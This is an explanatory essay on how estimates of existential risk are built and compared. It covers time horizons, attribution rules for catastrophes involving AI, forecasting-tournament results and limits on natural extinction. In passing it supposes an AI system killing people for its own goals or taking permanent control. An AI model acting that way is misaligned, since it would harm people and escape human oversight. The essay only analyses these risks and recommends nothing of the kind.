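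An estimate of the risk from asteroids would be useless without a time period. If a hazard has the same small chance of destroying humanity every year, the cumulative chance approaches 100% over a long enough period, unless something else destroys humanity first. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural hazards combined, the cumulative risk would reach 50% after about 6,900 centuries.

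Different time horizons may also explain why similar people seem to disagree. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports estimates from 44 people. A reader was surprised that these were higher than earlier estimates, most of which came from people at the same organisations, and suggested that one reason could be that many of the earlier estimates covered only the next 100 years.

Annual figures are the easiest to misread. Aird records a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of up to 0.008% a year for the risk of existential catastrophe from a pandemic, apparently a natural one. Over a century, that adds up to as much as 0.8%, which is 80 times Ord's estimate of 0.01% per century for natural pandemics, even though the annual figure looks slightly lower than his.

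### Converting between a century and a year

The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rate *r* is the same every year, humanity gets through *T* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*. The total risk *P* over the period is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*, which we can rearrange to find the annual rate:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

Stern's team assumed a risk of 0.1% a year, which becomes 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, over a century. The total is slightly below 10% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the previous years. In the other direction, Ord's 10% for AI over a century becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105% a year. Dividing by the number of years gives nearly the same result for small risks but understates large ones. Rees's 50% over 97 years is 0.71% a year by the formula and 0.52% by division.

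Converting estimates to a common period can reverse their order. Leslie estimated a 30% risk of extinction over five centuries, and the 2008 survey's estimate was 19% by 2100. In Aird's database, which converts both to risk per century, Leslie's estimate is 6.9% and the survey's is 20.5%.

Estimates with a fixed deadline also fall as the deadline approaches. If the risk of extinction were a constant 0.1% a year, the risk by 2100 would have been 8.8% at the time of the 2008 survey and would be about 7.1% at the end of 2026.

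### Which risks are steady

Natural hazards fit the formula best. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that nature has changed little in the past 10,000 years, so a natural extinction that did not happen in the last hundred centuries is unlikely in the next one. It applies Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has never occurred in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2). With 100 centuries, this gives 1/102, or about 1%. The paper calls the calculation naive and treats the result as an upper limit. Using all of the roughly 2,000 centuries of human existence lowers the estimate to 0.05%. Tracking asteroids has reduced the risk for this century further, but an undiscovered asteroid is about as likely to arrive in 2030 as in 2090.

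The risk of nuclear war probably isn't constant from year to year. It rises in a crisis and falls when the crisis ends, and it depends on how many weapons states have and who controls them. An average over a century may still be roughly right, but it is a poor guide to any particular year. The average also has to be estimated from a short period, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years.

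We can't assume that the risk from AI is the same every year. There is almost no risk of AI taking control of the world while systems are too weak to do it. The risk should rise steeply when much more capable systems arrive, and it may fall again if people learn to control them. Converting an AI estimate from one deadline to another therefore requires a view about when such systems will arrive. Hadshar derived an estimate of 5.8% by 2070 from figures by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, but had to assume that the probability of AGI rises in a straight line between 2043 and 2100.

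Assuming a constant rate could make Carlsmith's estimate look misleadingly similar to Ord's. His 5% over about 50 years would become 9.75% over 100 years, almost exactly Ord's 10%. But someone who expects the dangerous period to be over by 2070 would add very little for the following 50 years, while someone who expects AGI around 2080 would add a lot.

Suppose that a war and a new technology each have a 10% chance of ending humanity in the next century. The war is equally likely every year, so its risk over the next ten years is about 1%. The technology is certain to arrive during the century, and it brings a one-time 10% chance of ending humanity in the year it arrives.

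- If there is a 5% chance that the technology arrives within ten years, its risk over that period is 0.5%, half that of the war.
- If there is a 60% chance, its risk is 6%, about six times that of the war.

A table of risks per century would show the same 10% in every case. We also learn different things from surviving each cause. If the technology arrives in the eighth year and nothing goes wrong, its risk drops to zero, while the chance that war ends humanity in the rest of the century is still about 9%.

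### The XPT's ranking changes with the date

XPT participants gave forecasts for three dates, so we can see whether they expected the annual risks to stay constant. The table gives the superforecasters' medians from Hadshar. The last column shows the risk by 2030 that their 2100 forecast would imply if the annual risk were constant, counting eight years to 2030 and 78 to 2100.

| Cause | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 2030 at a constant rate |
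|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | | |
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.008% |
| Natural hazards except pathogens | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.0004% |
| **Catastrophe** | | | | |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.22% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.42% |
| Natural hazards except pathogens | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

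The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, and they also rated natural hazards above AI. For extinction by 2050, they ranked AI first, at three times the risk from nuclear weapons. They considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by every date, but the ratio falls from 50 for 2030 to less than 2 for 2100.

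The exact ratios for 2030 deserve little trust because they compare one chance in a million with one in 100,000, and few people can tell such small probabilities apart. But the ranking makes sense, since in 2022 there were thousands of nuclear weapons and no AI system that could have killed everyone.

Assuming a constant rate gives almost exactly the superforecasters' forecast for extinction from natural hazards by 2030, but nearly 400 times their forecast for extinction from AI. For nuclear weapons, the assumption works well for catastrophe but gives about eight times their forecast for extinction by 2030. The superforecasters may have thought that later nuclear wars would be deadlier, perhaps because arsenals could grow, but we can't confirm this from the forecasts alone.

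The AI experts' median forecasts for extinction from AI were 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. These imply an average annual risk of about 0.054% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.038% between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' annual risk rises between the same two periods, from 0.0015% to 0.007%. Only the experts' annual risk peaks early, as we would expect if the danger is greatest when very capable systems first appear.

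### If AGI arrives by 2070

The experts might have given higher figures only because they expected AGI sooner. The survey after the tournament partly tests this, because participants had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that would transform the world as profoundly. In a second version, participants had to assume "transformative AI", meaning that world output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak. Hadshar reports the medians.

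| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, with AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, with AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, with transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, with transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadruples the superforecasters' figure and triples the experts', but the experts' median is still six times as high. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 narrows the gap much more, because the superforecasters' figure triples while the experts' rises by only one percentage point. The experts seem to think that if AGI kills everyone, it will probably do so within a few decades, while the superforecasters allow for a much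 slower process. In these answers, the disagreement about how long any disaster would take to follow AGI matters more than the disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

The wording of the survey weakens this conclusion. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, but the follow-up was about the probability of human extinction, with no cause named. During the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100, and the experts as a whole gave 6%. These are the same as the medians with AGI by 2070. Hadshar treats the follow-up answers as forecasts of extinction from AI, and respondents may well have understood the question that way. But if they took it literally, their answers could mean that AGI hardly changes the total risk. The experts' medians also come from only 21 to 23 people.

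### How expectations have moved since 2022

Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 20.5% chance that AGI would exist by 2050 and a 74.8% chance that it would by 2100, with Bostrom judging whether it existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected from the LEAP panel in April and May 2026.

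LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a human. The experts and the superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047.

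The superforecasters' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%), about twice what superforecasters in 2022 gave for 2050. The probability for 2100 has risen only slightly, from about 75% to 80%. These comparisons are approximate because the two surveys had different participants and definitions, but they suggest that forecasters have changed their minds much more about when AGI will come than about whether it will come this century.

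The expected speed of AI progress matters most for short deadlines. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. If that estimate rose in proportion to the chance of AGI by then, it would double to about 0.06%, six times their estimate for nuclear weapons. Their estimate for AI by 2030 would have to rise more than tenfold to exceed the one for nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's forecasts, rapid progress multiplies the experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by more than 12 for 2030 but by only 5 for 2100.

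The panel's views are still changing. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from AI being a technology of the decade, like credit cards, to a technology of the century, like electricity.

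Even these forecasts are already dated. The median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in early May, before the survey closed.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compares many such forecasts with the results. He recalls predicting in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October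 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

This rapid progress is a reason to expect AGI sooner than forecasters did in 2022. The superforecasters' ranking for 2030, which puts AI behind both nuclear weapons and natural hazards, is therefore the one most in doubt.

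## Which cause is counted when several combine

Faster AI progress could increase the danger from pathogens and nuclear weapons as well as from AI itself, which makes it harder to decide which disasters to count under AI. Suppose terrorists design a pathogen with an AI system's help, release it, and kill a billion people. Someone could count that disaster under AI or engineered pandemics. Or suppose an AI-driven military system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, a government fires its nuclear missiles in response, and a billion people die in the war. Someone could count that one under AI or nuclear war. Two people who agree on how likely both disasters are can therefore still rank AI differently.

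### Three rules and three rankings

Under a direct-cause rule, only the thing that kills people counts, so the disasters are listed under pathogens and nuclear war. Under a contributing-cause rule, everything that played a part counts, so each disaster appears in two rows. Lawyers also use a "but-for" rule, under which something counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The AI system would count under this rule if the terrorists could not have made the pathogen on their own, but not if it only saved them a few weeks.

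An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of the next century, 80 of which contain a global catastrophe:

- In 10, an AI system kills people in pursuit of its own goals.
- In 30, people release a pathogen that they designed with AI's help. In 20 of these cases, they could not have made it without AI.
- In 10, people release a pathogen that they made without AI.
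- In 20, an AI-driven military system raises a false alarm that starts a nuclear war. In 5 of these cases, there would otherwise have been no war.
- In 10, a nuclear war starts without any involvement of AI.

| Rule | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear war | Sum of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 1% | 4% | 3% | 8% |
| Every contributing cause | 6% | 4% | 3% | 13% |
| But-for | 3.5% | 4% | 3% | 10.5% |

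AI ranks last under the direct-cause rule, first under the contributing-cause rule and second under the but-for rule. The chance of a catastrophe is 8% under all three rules.

The direct-cause rule is hard to apply consistently. An AI system trying to kill everyone would need a weapon, and might well use a pathogen. Strictly applied, the rule would count this as a pandemic and leave hardly any deaths to count under AI. Most people would blame the AI because it decided to kill, but they would then be classifying this catastrophe by who was responsible and the terrorists' attack by the weapon.

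The but-for rule requires comparing the actual world with another one, and people may choose different ones. One survey about AI risk scenarios counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this could include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without AGI, if an AGI that shared human values would have prevented the war. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. They guessed that few respondents had thought about this, although one respondent remembered being unsure what to do. In the invented example, the survey's definition could raise AI's figure to 8% if better AI would have prevented all 80 catastrophes.

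Another reader objected that the definition combines the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little. The resulting estimate is hard to compare with one for asteroids or pandemics, because nobody defines those risks to include disasters that an asteroid or a virus might have prevented.

### Risks and risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes existential risks, which could destroy humanity's potential directly, from risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely. The term "risk factor" comes from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for lung cancer. Ord's main example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival by itself but could push governments to develop deadlier weapons or stop them from cooperating against other dangers.

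Ord measures a risk factor's contribution by comparing the total risk as things stand with the total risk if the factor were as low as possible. AI can be both a risk and a risk factor. In the invented example, removing AI would prevent 35 of the 80 catastrophes, so its contribution is 3.5 percentage points, the same as under the but-for rule. But AI may also prevent disasters, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines. If removing AI would also allow 15 other catastrophes, its net contribution would fall to 2 points.

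Contributions of this kind overlap, so we can't add them up. The chance that at least one of two things happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Under the contributing-cause rule, adding the rows counts a catastrophe once for each of its causes. In the invented example, the rows add up to 13% because 50 of the 80 catastrophes appear in two rows. Subtracting the 5 percentage points that were counted twice gives the correct total of 8%.

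Some published lists include both risks and risk factors. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 threats to health this century, including natural pandemics and armed conflict as well as smoking, obesity and high blood pressure. The commission estimated the burden of each threat separately, so adding the estimates would count some of the same ill health more than once (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). In MIT's study of AI, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with practical safety measures, so the chances would add up to more than 120%.

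### Forecasts that count an event more than once

In 2024 seven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. They used the contributing-cause rule, so an attack with an AI-invented biological weapon during a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The table shows the main results with the range of individual forecasts, except for volcanoes, where the range comes from a model.

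| Danger | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18–40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15–30% |
| Third world war | 12% | 5–40% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% |
| Accidental biological or chemical disaster | 2.4% | 0.8–10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2–2% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | – |

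With the less likely dangers included, the rows add up to about 98%. This means that the forecasters expected about one row, on average, to come true within the decade, not that a disaster is almost certain. A single event could make several rows come true. A third world war, for example, would also count as a war. If we remove the two rows that are particular kinds of war and treat the rest as independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 61%.

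The forecasters did not all apply the rule in the same way. One assumed that AI-powered wars counted under AI and put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%. They gave a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if superintelligence arrives and 20% if it does not, which comes to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, matching the highest forecast for AI. In another comment, a forecaster doubted whether wars caused by AI counted. The range of 1% to 40% therefore reflects different readings of the question as well as different views of the danger.

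If everyone had followed the rule, an attack with an AI-designed pathogen would also count under biological weapons, so no more than 2.2 of AI's 10 percentage points could come from such attacks. The rest would have to come mostly from wars, takeovers and other kinds of AI disaster. The comparison is approximate because six people gave forecasts for AI and three for biological weapons.

Questions on Metaculus used a narrower idea of AI catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* (2023) reports that forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If a global catastrophe occurred, they gave a 46% chance that it would be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". Multiplying the two gives about 17%. A forecaster could reasonably decide that an AI system that helps a terrorist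 design a pathogen has not failed, because it may be doing what its user wants.

The *Lancet* commission considers only two threats capable of causing extinction this century: nuclear war followed by famine, and "malicious AI", which includes AI-made biological weapons. The commission's entry for pandemics covers only natural ones. According to *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), the commission took its odds of extinction from the XPT, whose organisers asked about engineered pathogens separately. The "malicious AI" category therefore doesn't quite match those figures.

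The mismatch makes little difference to the superforecasters' estimate, because they gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. It could matter more for the specialists' estimate. If AI were involved in every engineered pathogen, and the AI specialists had excluded all those cases from their 3%, adding the biological experts' 1% would raise it to about 4%.

### AI's share of the total in 2026

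In LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected the panel's forecasts of catastrophe from AI and from any cause. Respondents considered two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' forecasts without assuming either scenario. The table shows the experts' medians, with a dash where the two summaries give no figure.

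| Catastrophe and scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15% |
| Any cause, no assumption | – | 4.2% | 10% |

AI's median share of the total risk is about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. These figures are medians of the respondents' individual ratios of AI risk to total risk, which avoids the problems of dividing one median by another.

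Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share disagreed, and considered the main dangers other than AI substantial by themselves. They disagree partly about what will happen and partly about which catastrophes to count toward AI's share. If AI becomes as common as electricity, it will play some part in almost every war and epidemic. Its share would then approach 100% under the contributing-cause rule, even if it made none of those disasters more likely.

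The survey's wording doesn't make clear which rule respondents should have used. The institute describes the event both as an "AI-related" catastrophe and as one "directly caused by AI". A nuclear war that follows an AI system's false alarm is related to AI, but people could disagree about whether AI directly caused it.

The median forecasts imply roughly the same risk from causes other than AI whether progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the total risk is 15% and the risk attributed to AI is 10%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, AI's 2% risk is 30% of the total, so the total is about 6.7% and other causes account for 4.7%. These are rough figures because they combine medians. Respondents may have attributed almost all the extra danger from rapid progress to AI, including any wars and pandemics it would make more likely. Or they may have expected AI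 to prevent about as many other disasters as it makes worse.

Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would be more dangerous because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. Respondents most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. In most of these cases, AI would act through some other system, so people could still disagree about the cause afterward.

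AI could also be a risk factor by changing how countries are governed. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This could happen without any deaths, but it could make later wars more likely or harder to stop.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts by four leading AI models, which were asked about catastrophes with AI as the "proximate cause", a standard closer to the direct-cause rule. Their median for 2100 was 12.3% for an AI catastrophe and 19% for one from any cause, so AI's share was still about two thirds. This suggests that AI can rank first even under a stricter rule, but the evidence is weak. The models learned from human writing, which includes many earlier estimates, and it is unclear whether the "proximate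 cause" of a pandemic would be the pathogen's designer or the person who released it.

### Human-caused epidemics with and without AI

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by asking how much a risk would change if AI had certain abilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of this kind, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' medians were:

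| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with virus experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

If AI accounts for the whole difference between 0.3% and 1.5%, the but-for rule would assign 1.2 of the 1.5 percentage points, or 80% of the higher risk, to AI, whereas the direct-cause rule would assign all of it to pathogens. However, the comparison is not as clean as an experiment, because an AI that passes the virology test can probably do many other things too, and the 0.3% already allows for some chance that AI will have these abilities by 2028.

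The median respondent expected AI to pass the test only after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper on the study, but OpenAI's o3 model had passed it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk is now closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives a reason for caution. It describes a later trial by the nonprofit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with access to AI and the internet had completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively.

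The institute surveyed 77 superforecasters and specialists before they knew these results, and 65 of them answered again afterwards. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey counted laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so much of this risk may have nothing to do with AI. Respondents' median estimate would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The completed trial tested models from summer 2025, so it doesn't establish that today's far more capable models would be as little help.

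*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how AI affects the risk of attacks by a single person. It assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make viruses as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

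A global catastrophe would have to kill nearly 600 times as many people as that disaster, so we can't assume that AI would also account for 80% of the risk from the very worst pathogens. Its share could be higher, since few people could design such a pathogen without help, or lower, if making one required a state laboratory with skilled staff.

### How far overlap can move AI's rank

In the XPT, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance. Assuming they counted each event once, by its direct cause, AI's probability would equal that of nuclear weapons under the contributing-cause rule if AI played a part in 47% of nuclear catastrophes. If AI also helped to create every engineered pathogen, 27% would be enough. Neither figure seems far-fetched for a century in which armed forces are likely to rely more and more on AI, so nuclear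 war's first place in this ranking depends heavily on the rule.

AI already ranks first for extinction, and only a stricter rule for attributing extinctions to AI could change that. The superforecasters' estimates are 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons. These would be equal if an AI system used nuclear weapons in about 40% of the extinctions it caused and we counted those under nuclear war. The specialists' estimates, 3% for AI and 1% for engineered pathogens, would be equal if we moved only a third of AI's total to pathogens. The same is true of Ord's estimates, which have the same three-to-one ratio.

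But this reassignment requires classifying an AI's deliberate attack by the weapon it chose, which few people would do. It also works only for catastrophes that involve a weapon. If AI systems took permanent control without killing many people, there would be no pandemic or nuclear war to attribute the catastrophe to, so it would count under AI by all three rules.

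## How estimates for natural hazards, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are built

Estimates for natural hazards rest mostly on counts of past events and on how long humanity has survived. For nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, researchers have data only on the early steps towards a catastrophe, such as crises, epidemics and emissions. They model some of the later steps, but for every human-made risk, the estimated likelihood of the last step, from catastrophe to extinction, rests on argument.

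| Cause | What people can count | What they model | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | Years of human survival, craters, eruptions | Effects on climate and food | Whether modern society is more fragile |
| Nuclear war | Warheads, crises, false alarms | Fires, smoke, cooling, harvests | Whether war starts, how far it spreads, whether anyone survives |
| Pandemics | Past epidemics and their death tolls | How often much larger outbreaks would occur | What people could engineer and would release, whether anyone survives |
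| Climate change | Emissions, temperatures | Future warming | How societies would cope with extreme heat, whether anyone survives |

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on such dangers. They found that 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument.

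### A limit on natural extinction

Researchers can estimate the risk of human extinction from natural hazards without listing the hazards. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on how long humans have already survived. This method also covers hazards that nobody has discovered yet.

If the annual risk *r* is constant and small, the chance of surviving *T* years, (1 − *r*)^*T*, is very close to e^(−*rT*). A high *r* would make a long survival very unlikely, so we can reject values that are too high. If we reject every rate that would have given humanity less than a 10% chance of lasting this long, the highest rate left is

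*r* = ln(10) / *T* ≈ 2.3 / *T*

Modern human fossils found in Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. With *T* = 200,000, the limit is 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A more cautious person might reject only the rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. The 2.3 in the formula then becomes 13.8, and the limit rises to about 1 in 14,000 a year. An earlier starting point would lower both limits.

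| Starting point | Years of survival | Annual limit (10% chance of survival) | Annual limit (one-in-a-million chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

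An annual risk of 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700 over a century, close to Ord's 1 in 10,000 for all natural hazards. These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower.

One objection to the two-million-year record is that several species of *Homo* died out, and the genus survived only because others remained. But the lifetimes of individual species give a similar figure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, which implies an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 890,000 if the risk was constant. Correcting for gaps in the fossil record raises the median to 970,000 years and lowers the risk to 1 in 1.4 million.

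The geological record provides another check on the limit, which would be wrong if a natural disaster that usually killed everyone happened more often than it allows. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Only large volcanic eruptions may happen more often than the limit allows. One estimate is that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happens every 17,000 years.

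At that rate, humans have lived through about twelve such eruptions. If each had an 18% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only a 10% chance of surviving them all, so the typical risk from one eruption is probably lower. Communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause extinction, and that some scholars expect people to survive even an asteroid as large as the one linked to the dinosaurs' extinction.

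Estimating the risk from a particular natural hazard requires a judgement about who would survive it. An upper limit on the total risk from natural hazards can be calculated without that judgement, because it is based on how long humanity has survived. No comparable record exists for any human-made risk.

### Does our own survival bias the record?

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the Earth's long survival does not prove that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers exist only in places that have escaped them. They base their estimate on the ages of planets instead. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that such an event strikes at most once every billion years.

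Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the same problem could distort their limit. They assumed that humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their past. In their simplest model, even a very slow transition to that stage raises the limit only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 a year.

The effect is small because, if the risk of extinction were high, a species that developed science would usually find that it had a short history. Suppose that nature typically wiped out a species within 1,000 years, and that developing science typically took a million years. Nearly all of the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, after only a thousand years or so, whereas humans have existed for 200,000 years.

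The limit fails only if science takes an almost fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years, with practically no chance of appearing sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but this behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Such large gaps between human groups make it hard to believe that the timing was fixed.

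Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. A Martian who had watched Earth throughout human history, and who would exist whether or not humans survived, would treat 200,000 years of human survival as good evidence that natural extinction is rare. A human who knows the same facts should reach the same conclusion. If science takes a long time to develop, then humanity survived a long period at risk, which is evidence that the risk was low.

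Thomas adds that the limit depends partly on what people believed beforehand, so someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high extinction rate could still believe in one after seeing the record. But the dispute over observers hardly affects the comparison with other causes, because the correction is usually less than a factor of two.

### Old hazards and a new kind of society

A more serious problem is that the limit applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the calculation ignores how natural hazards interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how regions would withstand a global catastrophe, explains that risk depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard. The risk from asteroids may therefore have changed over the past 100,000 years,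 even if asteroids are no more frequent, because people now live very differently.

A severe solar storm would have done nothing to people without electricity, but now it could damage power grids. A government might mistake a small asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. A disease that would once have died out with a single isolated group, perhaps leaving no trace for archaeologists, can now spread around the world with travellers.

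Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions could make natural hazards worse. By their estimates, natural disease could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year only if modern life had made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times using their lowest upper limit on the natural extinction rate. Most of that risk would then be human-made. Other modern changes have made people safer, because humans are now far more numerous and live in many more places.

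This answer is good for extinction but weaker for the collapse of civilisation. Farming and settled life began about 10,000 years ago. Using that as *T* gives a limit of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century, about 200 times the lowest limit on extinction. Industrial society has existed for just over 200 years, so its survival rules out only natural risks above about 1% a year. We can therefore be much more confident that natural hazards will not kill everyone than that they will not cause a permanent collapse.

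### From nuclear crises to nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If we apply the same formula to these 81 years, we can reject only annual risks above 2.8%. At that rate, a nuclear war within a century would be about 94% likely. The record also fits a risk close to zero, so we need other evidence to narrow the range.

Near misses can help show how likely rare disasters are. Beard and colleagues cite the catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo's point that rare events are often missing from short records. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a hundred years. Someone who counted only impacts in a century without any would underestimate the danger, but could correct the mistake by also counting asteroids that passed close by.

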